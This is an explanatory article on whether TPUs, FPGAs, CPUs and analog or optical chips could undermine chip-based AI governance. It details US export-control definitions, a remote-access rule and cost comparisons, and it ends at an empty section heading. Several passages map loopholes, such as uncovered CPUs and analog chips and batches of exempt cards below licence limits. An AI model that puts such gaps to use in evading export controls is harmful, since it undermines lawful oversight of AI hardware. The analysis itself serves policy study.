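# Whether non-GPU hardware could undermine chip-based AI governance

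## What chip-based governance depends on

Chip-based governance is policy that steers how artificial intelligence develops by controlling, counting or monitoring the chips it runs on. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union places extra duties on developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation. These policies depend on the assumption that advanced AI needs large numbers of a few kinds of chip, that only a handful of companies can make them, and that outsiders can find and count them. Lawmakers mostly had in mind graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Other hardware can do the same arithmetic, so the assumption holds only as long as that hardware cannot do enough of it cheaply.

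### The arithmetic and the chips that do it

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mainly of numbers called weights, arranged in large tables called matrices. To process text, a computer converts it into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 Google DeepMind book *How To Scale Your Model*, treats a whole model as little more than a series of such multiplications. Multiplying a matrix of B rows and D columns by one of D rows and F columns takes about 2 × B × D × F operations, because each of the B × F results is a sum of D products. In a language model, D and F usually exceed 8,000, so one such multiplication on a thousand words or word-pieces takes more than 10^11 operations. The products do not depend on one another, so a chip with many multipliers can compute thousands of them at once.

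Almost any processor can do this work, but processors differ in how much of their silicon is used for it. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has a modest number of versatile cores, and much of its area is used to fetch and schedule instructions. A GPU has far more cores, each of them simpler. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores specialised in matrix multiplication and attached to fast memory.

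An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) gives up more versatility. The best-known example in AI is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes its core as a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers, or 256 by 256 in one later version. The chip loads weights into the grid and streams inputs through it. Each cell multiplies the two numbers it holds, adds the sum arriving from the cell above and passes the total down, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it in many multiplications. Nvidia has since built matrix units into its GPUs, and the two designs are now fairly similar.

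A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewire after manufacture. An engineer can lay out a matrix multiplier on it without paying a factory for a new chip, but the flexible wiring takes up area and slows the circuit. Analog chips multiply with physical quantities instead of digital logic. In a common design, each weight is an electrical conductance and each input is a voltage. The current that flows is their product, and currents that meet on one wire add up. Some optical processors do something similar with light. Noise limits the precision of both, and converting signals to and from digital form uses energy.

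### Training, inference and the limits of peak speed

Training sets a model's weights by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, whereas training a leading model takes thousands or tens of thousands working together. Even so, most AI computing goes to inference because so many people use the models.

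The two jobs also strain different parts of the hardware. Suppliers advertise peak speed, the number of operations a chip can do each second if it never has to wait for data. Whether it has to wait depends on memory capacity (how much data the chip can hold), memory bandwidth (how fast the data reaches the multipliers) and the links to other chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. Nvidia's specification sheet gives twice that figure, which applies only when half of the weights are zero, in a fixed pattern. The chip holds 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), reads it at 3.35 terabytes a second, and exchanges data with neighbouring GPUs at 900 gigabytes a second.

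A model with 200 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 400 gigabytes. Five H100s could just hold it, and eight would hold it comfortably, with 50 gigabytes on each. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), the eight chips must read every weight from memory, which takes about 15 milliseconds. Serving a single user requires two operations per weight, or 4 × 10^11 per token, but the chips could do about 300 times as many in that time. Their multipliers are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. To keep them busy, the operator must serve about 300 requests together, so that the chips read the weights once for all of them. How To Scale Your Model derives a nearly identical figure, 298, from the ratio of the H100's computing speed to its memory bandwidth.

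Training handles very large batches of data, so memory bandwidth limits it less. Links between chips matter more, because the chips must keep combining partial results. Up to 256 H100s can be wired together so that each can reach any other directly. TPUs connect only to their nearest neighbours, which makes wiring cheaper and allows one version to join 8,960 chips in a single system. Hardware that lacks fast links of either kind may train a large model poorly even if its total theoretical speed is high.

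A regulator who looks only at peak speed will therefore misjudge some chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as unsolved which specifications make a chip suitable for AI work, and how much is lost when a developer replaces a few strong chips with many weak ones of the same total speed. The industry's measured growth already depends on which measure is used. According to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

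### Three policy tools and one supply chain

Export controls are the most forceful tool in use. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with advanced chipmaking equipment and software. It revised the rules a year later. Officials decide which chips to control largely by a score that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The controls left out most consumer products, such as gaming cards.

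A government can also track chips. Proposals include an international registry of who holds which AI chips and where, and a requirement that cloud companies identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power.

The remaining tool is the threshold, which attaches duties to training runs or clusters (groups of chips that work as one system) above a set size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s. Fixed thresholds cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast by the Centre for the Governance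 of AI (GovAI), projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

Export controls depend most on how companies make advanced chips. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The machines that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Foundries then manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan's TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the foundry market at process nodes of 10 nanometres and below, and South Korea's Samsung held the rest. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its HBM closely enough to work as one unit. Each of these steps is a chokepoint because a government with influence over one or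 a few suppliers can block production elsewhere.

### The case for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues (2024) gave the standard argument for using this leverage. The essay series *Transformative AI and Compute* credits Anderljung and Carlier (2021) with the earlier observation that computing power, or "compute", has features that make it easier to govern than talent, ideas or data. The 2024 paper names four such features.

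Compute is *detectable*, because a large AI system fills a building and draws dozens of megawatts. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which isn't possible with a published algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, with only one manufacturer for some steps in chipmaking. By comparison, each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the body that coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators would also need to target only a small share of chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

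The four properties rest on the claim that developers have increased training compute mostly by buying more chips. The compute that developers used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or more. A policy that limits how many chips someone can buy should therefore limit what they can train.

Physical goods are plainly easier to withhold than files, but the evidence on concentration is weaker. The figures describe the industry of 2020 to 2023, and Nvidia's share of over 90% is a share of data-centre *GPU* design, which excludes the TPUs that Google designs for itself. Several of the paper's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on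 those grounds healthy.

The authors also acknowledged that hardware could change. They expected actors without high-end chips to try using more lower-grade ones. They also expected export controls to strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain free of US involvement. They saw no fundamental obstacle to training on many linked gaming GPUs, and thought the loss of performance might not deter a determined actor. They discussed more exotic machines only briefly. A footnote describes optical computing as mostly speculative and quantum computing as distant and ill-suited to training. They judged neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, to be useful mainly for inference and probably still dependent on the silicon supply chain. They recommended that regulators review their lists and thresholds at least once a year.

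The main reply to the problem of progress is to distinguish absolute from relative capability. Controls can only delay access to any fixed level of AI, because that level gets cheaper to reach. But the most capable models of the day may still need so much compute that only a few actors can gather it, as long as adding compute keeps improving models. A new hardware path could therefore defeat a policy meant to deny everyone a certain capability while barely affecting one meant to preserve a lead.

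### When other hardware undermines governance

A hardware path undermines chip-based governance only if it supplies enough useful compute at a price the actor can pay, and falls outside the rules or avoids the chokepoints. Computing capacity listed on a specification sheet isn't useful if slow memory or slow links leave it idle. Usefulness also depends on the job, since a chip may be good enough for inference but unsuitable for training.

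A chip that escapes the rules usually threatens governance less than one that avoids the supply chokepoints. If a chip is legal to export only because of how officials drafted the rule, they can redraft it. Nvidia designed its A800 to comply with the 2022 controls, and it sold well in China until the 2023 revision. But redrafting can't stop a chip whose lithography, fabrication, memory and packaging all come from suppliers beyond the controlling government's influence. Training thresholds count operations whatever the chip, so a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train on FPGAs would fall under the EU's rule just as one trained on H100s would. Unusual hardware helps a developer evade such a threshold only if it makes the training run harder to notice.

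Much also depends on who is trying:

- A state with its own chip factories can subsidise expensive chips, accept high power bills and ignore foreign licences. Its constraint is production: how many processors its factories can turn out, and how much memory it can obtain for them.
- A company in a restricted country can buy domestic chips, import uncontrolled ones or rent capacity abroad. It has competitors and deadlines, so price and working software count for more than they do for a state.
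- A small private group has to take what the open market offers. It might escape attention, but it has little money and cannot order chips from a foundry.

Chip controls have never done much to restrict a small group's cheapest options. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model with public weights. Alternative hardware would change what such a group can do only if it let the group train models at large scale.

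### A yardstick of 3,250 H100s

Such different machines can be compared by the number needed to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. At that utilisation, an H100 does about 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, or 3.08 × 10^21 over 90 days (7.776 million seconds), so the task would take about 3,250 H100s.

The number of chips needed changes in proportion to the assumptions. Sastry and colleagues used 30% utilisation in a similar calculation, which would raise the count to about 4,330. At the original utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,500. The original task is modest by the standards of late 2026, since it takes about half the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, so the yardstick is roughly 1/5,000 of the world's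 stock. An actor who passes it can train a large model but has far less compute than the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had somewhat under 4 million H100-equivalents at that date.

Five measures allow a comparison with other hardware.

| Measure | H100 baseline for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Units needed | About 3,250 |
| Price | About $39 million in rent, at the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues took from 2023 cloud prices |
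| Power | About 2.3 megawatts for the chips, 4.1 with their servers, before cooling |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes per chip at 3.35 terabytes a second; 260 terabytes in total |
| Chokepoints | Advanced lithography, TSMC's fabrication and packaging, HBM |

The four-megawatt power figure weakens one part of the case for compute governance. The largest AI systems are conspicuous because they draw dozens of megawatts, but an inspector would need more than satellite images of large buildings to find a cluster this small. Epoch AI's chip prices are also not all directly comparable. For chips on open sale, it records what the final customer pays, but for Google's TPUs it has used what Google pays its suppliers, which leaves out the margin an outside buyer would have to pay.

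## How US export rules define a controlled chip

US law identifies the AI chips it restricts mainly through entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, wrote the entry in October 2022 (BIS, 2022). The entry set performance thresholds instead of naming products, so a GPU, a TPU and an FPGA of equal performance should all need the same licence. In practice, which chips are covered depends largely on how BIS defines performance, and it replaced its first definition after about a year.

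### The first version: arithmetic and links

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding its connections to working memory. Its peak speed in trillions of operations a second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. For example, 600 TOPS on 8-bit numbers and 300 TOPS on 16-bit numbers both give exactly 4,800.

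Analog hardware doesn't fit this formula, because a voltage or a light level has no bit length. BIS wrote a separate clause for analog units, under which the exporter multiplied TOPS by 8 whatever the precision. The limit for an analog chip was therefore 600 TOPS. Another clause added digital and analog scores together, so a chip with 3,000 points from digital circuits and 2,000 from analog ones exceeded the threshold. The technical notes listed the units that counted, including photonic units, units built from memristors (components that store a value as a resistance), and spiking units, which imitate the pulses of nerve cells.

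The notes also defined operations in an unusual way. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and every adjustable weight counted as an input. An analog circuit that combines 1,000 signals with 1,000 weights therefore has 2,000 inputs and performs 3,999 operations. The usual industry count would be 2,000, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Read literally, the clause could have covered an analog chip advertised at only about 300 TOPS. But under another note, exporters had to assume the highest speed in the maker's manual or brochure, which suggests that the advertised figure applied.

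The link condition turned out to be the weak point in the rule. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, exchanges 600 gigabytes a second with neighbouring GPUs. Nvidia cut this to 400 for the A800, its version for China, without reducing its arithmetic performance. The A800 therefore needed no licence under 3A090, even though it kept the A100's score of 4,992. BIS concluded in 2023 that some chips outside the entry "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

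### Total processing performance

In its revision of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed link speed from the entry. (Its reply to one public comment still states that 3A090 keeps the link test, but the text of the entry contains none.) The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, uses whichever precision gives the highest score, and ignores the doubled speeds that makers quote for matrices with many zeros. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP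 is practically the same at either precision.

Buyers could have avoided a limit on TPP alone by ordering three chips a third the size. BIS therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Together, the two measures define a stricter class, 3A090.a, and a less strict one, 3A090.b.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
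| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A designer can lower a chip's density by spreading the same arithmetic over more silicon, but that is expensive. To get below a density of 1.6, a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than three and a half times the area of an H100.

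BIS has since renumbered the notes and added a paragraph, 3A090.c, for HBM. Its 2026 rules still use TPP and refer to 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

The next table applies the 2023 limits to nine chips. The GPU and FPGA speeds are the makers' figures for dense matrices. The speeds for the two CPUs are the number of cores times the base clock times 1,024, the number of 16-bit operations Intel's matrix unit performs per core per clock cycle. The CPU densities are based on approximate die sizes.

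| Chip | Peak speed (TOPS) | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 at 16 bits | 4,992 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 at 16 bits | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | Outside |
| Nvidia L4, small data-centre card | 121 at 16 bits | 1,936 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti, gaming card | 160 at 16 bits | 2,566 | 8.7 | Exempt as a gaming card |
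| Nvidia RTX 4090, gaming card | 661 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, with an easier route |
| AMD Alveo U280, data-centre FPGA | 24.5 at 8 bits | 196 | Not needed | Outside |
| Intel Xeon 8480+, 56-core CPU | 115 at 16 bits | 1,835 | About 1.2 | Outside |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, 128-core CPU | 262 at 16 bits | 4,194 | About 1.8 | 3A090.b, if the entry covers CPUs |

The A100 exceeds the main threshold by only 4%, which suggests that BIS set the threshold to catch it. The FPGA is far below every limit. Even Intel's Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA with extra circuits for AI, reaches only about 143 TOPS at 8 bits, which gives it a TPP of 1,144.

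Nvidia's L4 data-centre card and RTX 4070 Ti gaming card contain the same die. The gaming card is faster, but only the L4 needs a licence. Note 2 to the entry exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that is not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 is too fast for that exemption, but the 2023 rule gave such chips a licence exception, under which the exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment to China and the government has 25 days to object. Chips in the milder class got the same exception. BIS made these allowances because it did not want its limits to spread gradually to ordinary consumer electronics. As a result, a product's legal status can depend on how the seller markets it, which doesn't matter to a buyer who wants it for matrix arithmetic.

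### CPUs, analog chips and old transistors

Note 1 to 3A090 lists kinds of chip that the entry includes: GPUs, "tensor processing units (TPUs), neural processors, in-memory processors" and several others, ending with programmable logic devices and ASICs. It omits CPUs, which come first in a very similar list attached to 3A991.p, an entry for weaker chips that starts at 8 TOPS. An exporter could reasonably argue that BIS left CPUs out of 3A090 on purpose. The counterargument is that a list introduced by "include" need not be complete, and that a CPU is plainly an integrated circuit with digital processing units, which is all the entry itself requires.

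Until recently, CPUs scored too low for this to matter. But Intel now builds matrix multipliers into every core of its server processors, and the 128-core Xeon has more than 80% of an A100's TPP. Its density is too low for the stricter class but high enough for the milder one. Both CPUs in the table would score higher at their boost clocks, and the rule uses the theoretical maximum. If 3A090 doesn't apply, a CPU falls under 3A991.p, which requires a licence for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea. Even then, a separate end-use control can restrict CPUs, because it covers certain items intended for a supercomputer in China.

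The wording on analog chips got looser in 2023. The entry now begins with integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" and no longer has a separate clause for analog units, so a purely analog chip may fall outside it at any speed. However, most useful analog chips also need digital circuits for control and for the steps between matrix multiplications. Such a hybrid could be covered, and its analog multipliers would count toward the total because the TPP formula adds up *all* processing units on the chip. With the fixed factor of 8 gone, the exporter has to determine the "bit length" of an input that is a voltage. One could use the precision of the converter that produces the voltage, but the formula does not specify this.

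Entry 4A090, which covers computers, does not fill the gap. A computer falls under 4A090 only if it contains a chip that meets the limits of 3A090.a. A note to 4A090 expressly includes analog computers, but it does not extend the controls to those whose chips fall outside 3A090.a. In 2022, 3A090 had an analog clause that matched the note.

Entry 4A004 is older and broader. It covers "neural computers", "optical computers" and their specially designed components with no minimum performance, but its definitions are narrow. A neural computer must be designed to mimic neurons and must have hardware that can change the weights and the number of connections in response to earlier data. Many analog inference chips probably don't qualify, because they hold fixed weights that the owner loads in advance. An optical computer must use light to represent data and have logic elements based on "directly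 coupled optical devices". That fits an all-optical machine better than one that multiplies with light and does everything else electronically. The entry also covers "systolic array computers" (a systolic array is a grid like the one inside a TPU), but only if the user can control the flow of data at the level of logic gates, which TPU users can't do.

When exporters calculate density, they count only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the surface of the silicon. Foundries adopted these transistors at about the 16-nanometre node. Excluding planar dies prevents a designer from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon made on an older process. If a chip has only planar transistors, the counted area is zero, so the density is undefined and the sensible reading is that only the 4,800 limit applies.

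Google's first TPU gives a rough estimate of how much a designer could gain from this. Built at 28 nanometres with planar transistors, it did 92 TOPS at 8 bits on at most 331 square millimetres, for a TPP of 736. Enlarged to 800 square millimetres, close to the most that lithography machines can print as one die, the same design would reach about 1,780. That is slightly above the lowest limit of 1,600, but only a ninth of an H100's score. A package with several such dies could score higher, but it would use a lot of power for its performance.

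One company told BIS that an FPGA, a type of programmable chip, has no inherent calculating ability, since its speed depends on the circuit the owner puts on it. BIS replied that the simpler formula dealt with the problem. In effect it does, because the exporter can use the highest speed the maker advertises, though a customer's own design might perform differently.

The CPU and analog gaps are drafting problems that BIS could fix with a sentence each, and they involve modest amounts of computing so far. TPP's more serious weakness is that it measures only arithmetic.

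### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

Nvidia's H20 illustrates that weakness. It has 15% of the H100's TPP and stays below every limit in the table, but its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for one user, so the H20 can do this somewhat faster than the H100. But at equal utilisation, the yardstick training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take about 21,700 H20s instead of 3,250 H100s. The 2023 limits thus restrained training much more than inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter, without changing 3A090, that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link bandwidth. Later that year the government began to approve sales.

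August Ning and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University proposed a more general remedy in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (2025). They argued that regulators should limit the architectural features that determine a chip's AI performance, such as memory bandwidth, and rely less on peak arithmetic speed. Such a rule could target AI hardware more precisely without restricting gaming chips, since games need plenty of arithmetic but not the same memory system. However, the right features to limit vary with the workload and the chip design, so a limit that suits today's GPUs could miss a chip that supplies data to its multipliers in another way.

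The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a step in this direction in January 2026, although it did so while relaxing the controls. Before then, it generally presumed that it would refuse a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes a second. DRAM is ordinary working memory, and HBM is stacked DRAM. The rule's examples are Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and reads its memory at 4,800 gigabytes a second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit, while Nvidia's newer B200 is well over it at about 36,000.

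An application has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and exports will not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity that American customers need.
- The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau is at most half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers, names certain foreign remote users and keeps the chips physically secure.
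- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny applications to send the same chip to China from a third country. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The rule lets officials refuse licenses, so it does not guarantee China any supply. But a company that can get licensed H200s has much less reason to use slow or awkward substitutes. The appeal of other hardware to Chinese developers therefore depends partly on US export decisions.

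The new bandwidth measure also leaves out SRAM, the memory built into the processor die. It counts only traffic between the chip and DRAM, wherever the DRAM sits, and excludes any that already forms part of the chip's link bandwidth. A chip that keeps all its weights in SRAM could read them far faster than an H200 and still score zero on this measure. Such a chip remains subject to the TPP ceiling, and to 3A090 itself if its arithmetic is fast enough, so the omission affects only whether its maker can ask for case-by-case review.

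### Chips made outside the United States

A control on goods leaving the United States would miss any chips that TSMC shipped straight from Taiwan to China. BIS reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain foreign-made goods under US export law. An exporter who wants to know whether the version for advanced computing applies has to check three things in turn:

1. The chip, or a computer that contains it, meets the limits of 3A090 or 4A090.
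2. The chip is the direct product of specified US software or technology, for example because its designers used American design software. It also counts if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself a product of such technology.
3. The chip is going to a destination within the scope of the rule.

If all three hold, the exporter in Taiwan needs a licence wherever an American exporter would. The second condition excludes very little, since practically every advanced chip factory relies on American tools or software. Because the first condition refers back to 3A090, it applies in the same way to GPUs and to a company's private ASICs. This version of the rule does not cover chips below the limits, although other versions cover supercomputers and 28 named Chinese organisations.

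The third condition, destination, has widened. In 2022 it was China. The 2023 revision added many other countries because BIS feared that traders would send chips on to China through them. By November 2026 US law applied to the chip anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Whether the exporter needs a licence still depends on the country and the customer.

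BIS also foresaw that a Chinese company might design a controlled chip and order it from a foreign foundry. Since 2022, a company that sends such a design out of China has needed a US licence if it made the design with certain American software. BIS advised foundries to confirm that the company has this licence, and a January 2025 rule required them to do further checks on who their customers are.

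The rule is much harder to enforce within China. A Chinese foundry that uses American machines may well be making goods subject to US control, but American officials cannot stop a delivery from Shanghai to Beijing. The United States instead relies on withholding the machines, HBM and other inputs the foundry needs.

### Renting chips abroad

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply 3A090 chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre is elsewhere, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement remained in force, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips owned by others to train its models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, repeated in 2014, that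 cloud computing did not count as an export.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removes much of the gap between the controls on remote access and those on physical shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the rule's aim. A supplier now needs a licence to send covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across linked data centres.

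That equals about 758 H100s, less than a quarter of the yardstick cluster. At 40% utilisation, they would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore affects anyone who wants to train a large model quickly in one rented cluster, but not smaller customers.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers transfers and changes of use after a chip's first sale, and it still applies when a covered American chip is built into a foreign product. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also tightened licensing for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion.

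The rule applies to items in 3A090 (except the paragraph on HBM), 4A090 and a few related entries, so all the exemptions described above apply here too. About 4,700 RTX 4070 Ti cards, or 61,000 Alveo U280s, have a combined TPP of 12 million. A supplier could send either batch to a foreign data centre with Chinese customers without a licence under this rule.

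## Custom chips made at TSMC: Google's TPU and the Sophgo orders

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their AI chips and pay a foundry, usually TSMC, to make them. A company that wants to do without Nvidia therefore needs a good design and a factory that can make it. Google has had good designs for about ten years. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, had one too, but since 2020 US rules had barred TSMC from making it. Huawei appears to have obtained more than two million dies from TSMC anyway, through orders that another Chinese company placed.

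### Inside a systolic array

Engineers call the TPU's grid of multipliers a systolic array because numbers move through it at each tick of the chip's clock, like blood with each heartbeat. Suppose a grid with two rows and two columns holds the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the inputs are 5 and 6. The left column should produce 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23, and the right column 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34.

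1. In the first clock cycle, the 5 enters the top left cell, which multiplies it by 1. The cell sends the product down and the original 5 to the right.
2. In the second cycle, the top right cell multiplies the 5 by 2 and sends 10 down. At the same time the 6 enters the bottom left cell, which multiplies it by 3, adds the 5 from above and outputs 23.
3. In the third cycle, the 6 reaches the bottom right cell, which multiplies it by 4, adds the 10 from above and outputs 34.

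The next pair of inputs can follow one cycle later, so a long stream keeps every cell busy. In a grid of 128 by 128, only 128 new inputs per cycle feed 16,384 multiplications. The cells pass intermediate sums directly to one another, which saves the energy and circuitry that an ordinary processor uses to store and fetch them.

The drawback is the time it takes to fill and empty the grid. The last result for the first row of inputs leaves a 128-by-128 grid in cycle 255. If the chip processes only eight rows and then stops, it takes 262 cycles, and each cell does useful work in eight of them, or 3%. With 8,192 rows, each cell does useful work in 97% of the cycles. Real chips waste less time because they overlap one job with the next, but the design still works best on large, regular multiplications, which make up most of training.

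H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described systolic arrays in the late 1970s, and Google published the layout of its first TPU in 2017, so no government can now withhold the idea. Zhonghao Xinying, a Chinese company whose founder worked on TPUs at Google, already sells a chip of this type and advertises it as 1.5 times as fast as Nvidia's A100.

### TPUs in frontier training

The first TPU, which Google began using in 2015, could run models but not train them. Later versions could do both. Google trained PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips. The PaLM paper reports a utilisation of about 46%, somewhat better than the yardstick's 40%. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several linked groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in more than one data centre, according to the model's 2025 technical report. Similarly, Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips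 for Anthropic by October 2025, and Anthropic uses them to train and run its Claude models.

Demand for TPUs from outside Google has grown quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. One million TPUs would amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents if all were Ironwoods, the version Google released to cloud customers in November 2025.

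The table compares two TPUs with two Nvidia chips. The speeds are the makers' figures for dense 16-bit arithmetic. The power figures include each chip's share of the power for its server or pod (the largest group of TPUs that Google wires together).

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations a second) | HBM (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | Power per chip (kilowatts) | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in 90 days |
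|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.3 | 3,250 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 1.8 | 1,430 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 95 | 2.8 | Not published | 7,000 |
| TPU Ironwood | 2,307 | 192 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 1,390 |

Ironwood roughly matches the B200 in speed and memory. A full pod of 9,216 Ironwoods could complete the yardstick run in two weeks. The TPU also seems to need less power, about 1.5 megawatts for the run compared with 2.6 for B200s and 4.1 for H100s. The comparison is rough because Nvidia publishes the maximum power draw of a server, while Google gives a round figure of nearly 10 megawatts for a pod.

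The TPU's advantage on price is less clear. In 2025 Google listed the v5p at $4.20 per chip-hour and Trillium, a newer version that is twice as fast, at $2.70. The yardstick run would cost $64 million on the v5p and $20 million on Trillium. On H100s it would cost $39 million at the 2023 price of $5.60 per chip-hour, but by 2025 smaller cloud companies were renting out H100s for $2 to $3, which lowers the cost to between $14 million and $21 million. Google itself saves more by using TPUs, because it doesn't pay Nvidia's gross margin of more than 70%.

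So a custom chip can replace Nvidia's in frontier training, and cheaply enough to matter commercially, but it still depends on the same chokepoints. TSMC makes the TPU's processor dies, the memory comes from the same few HBM suppliers that Nvidia uses, and advanced packaging joins the dies and memory. The 1,390 Ironwoods in the table need about 267 terabytes of HBM, slightly more than the 3,250 H100s. The export rules also treat Google's and Nvidia's chips alike, and Ironwood's TPP of about 36,900 is more than seven times the main limit.

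TPUs do make it harder to count the world's AI chips. Epoch AI has estimated that Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out, so a registry compiled from sales records would miss many of them. A regulator who wanted a full count would need to collect production figures from TSMC or require owners to report the chips they hold.

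### The Sophgo orders

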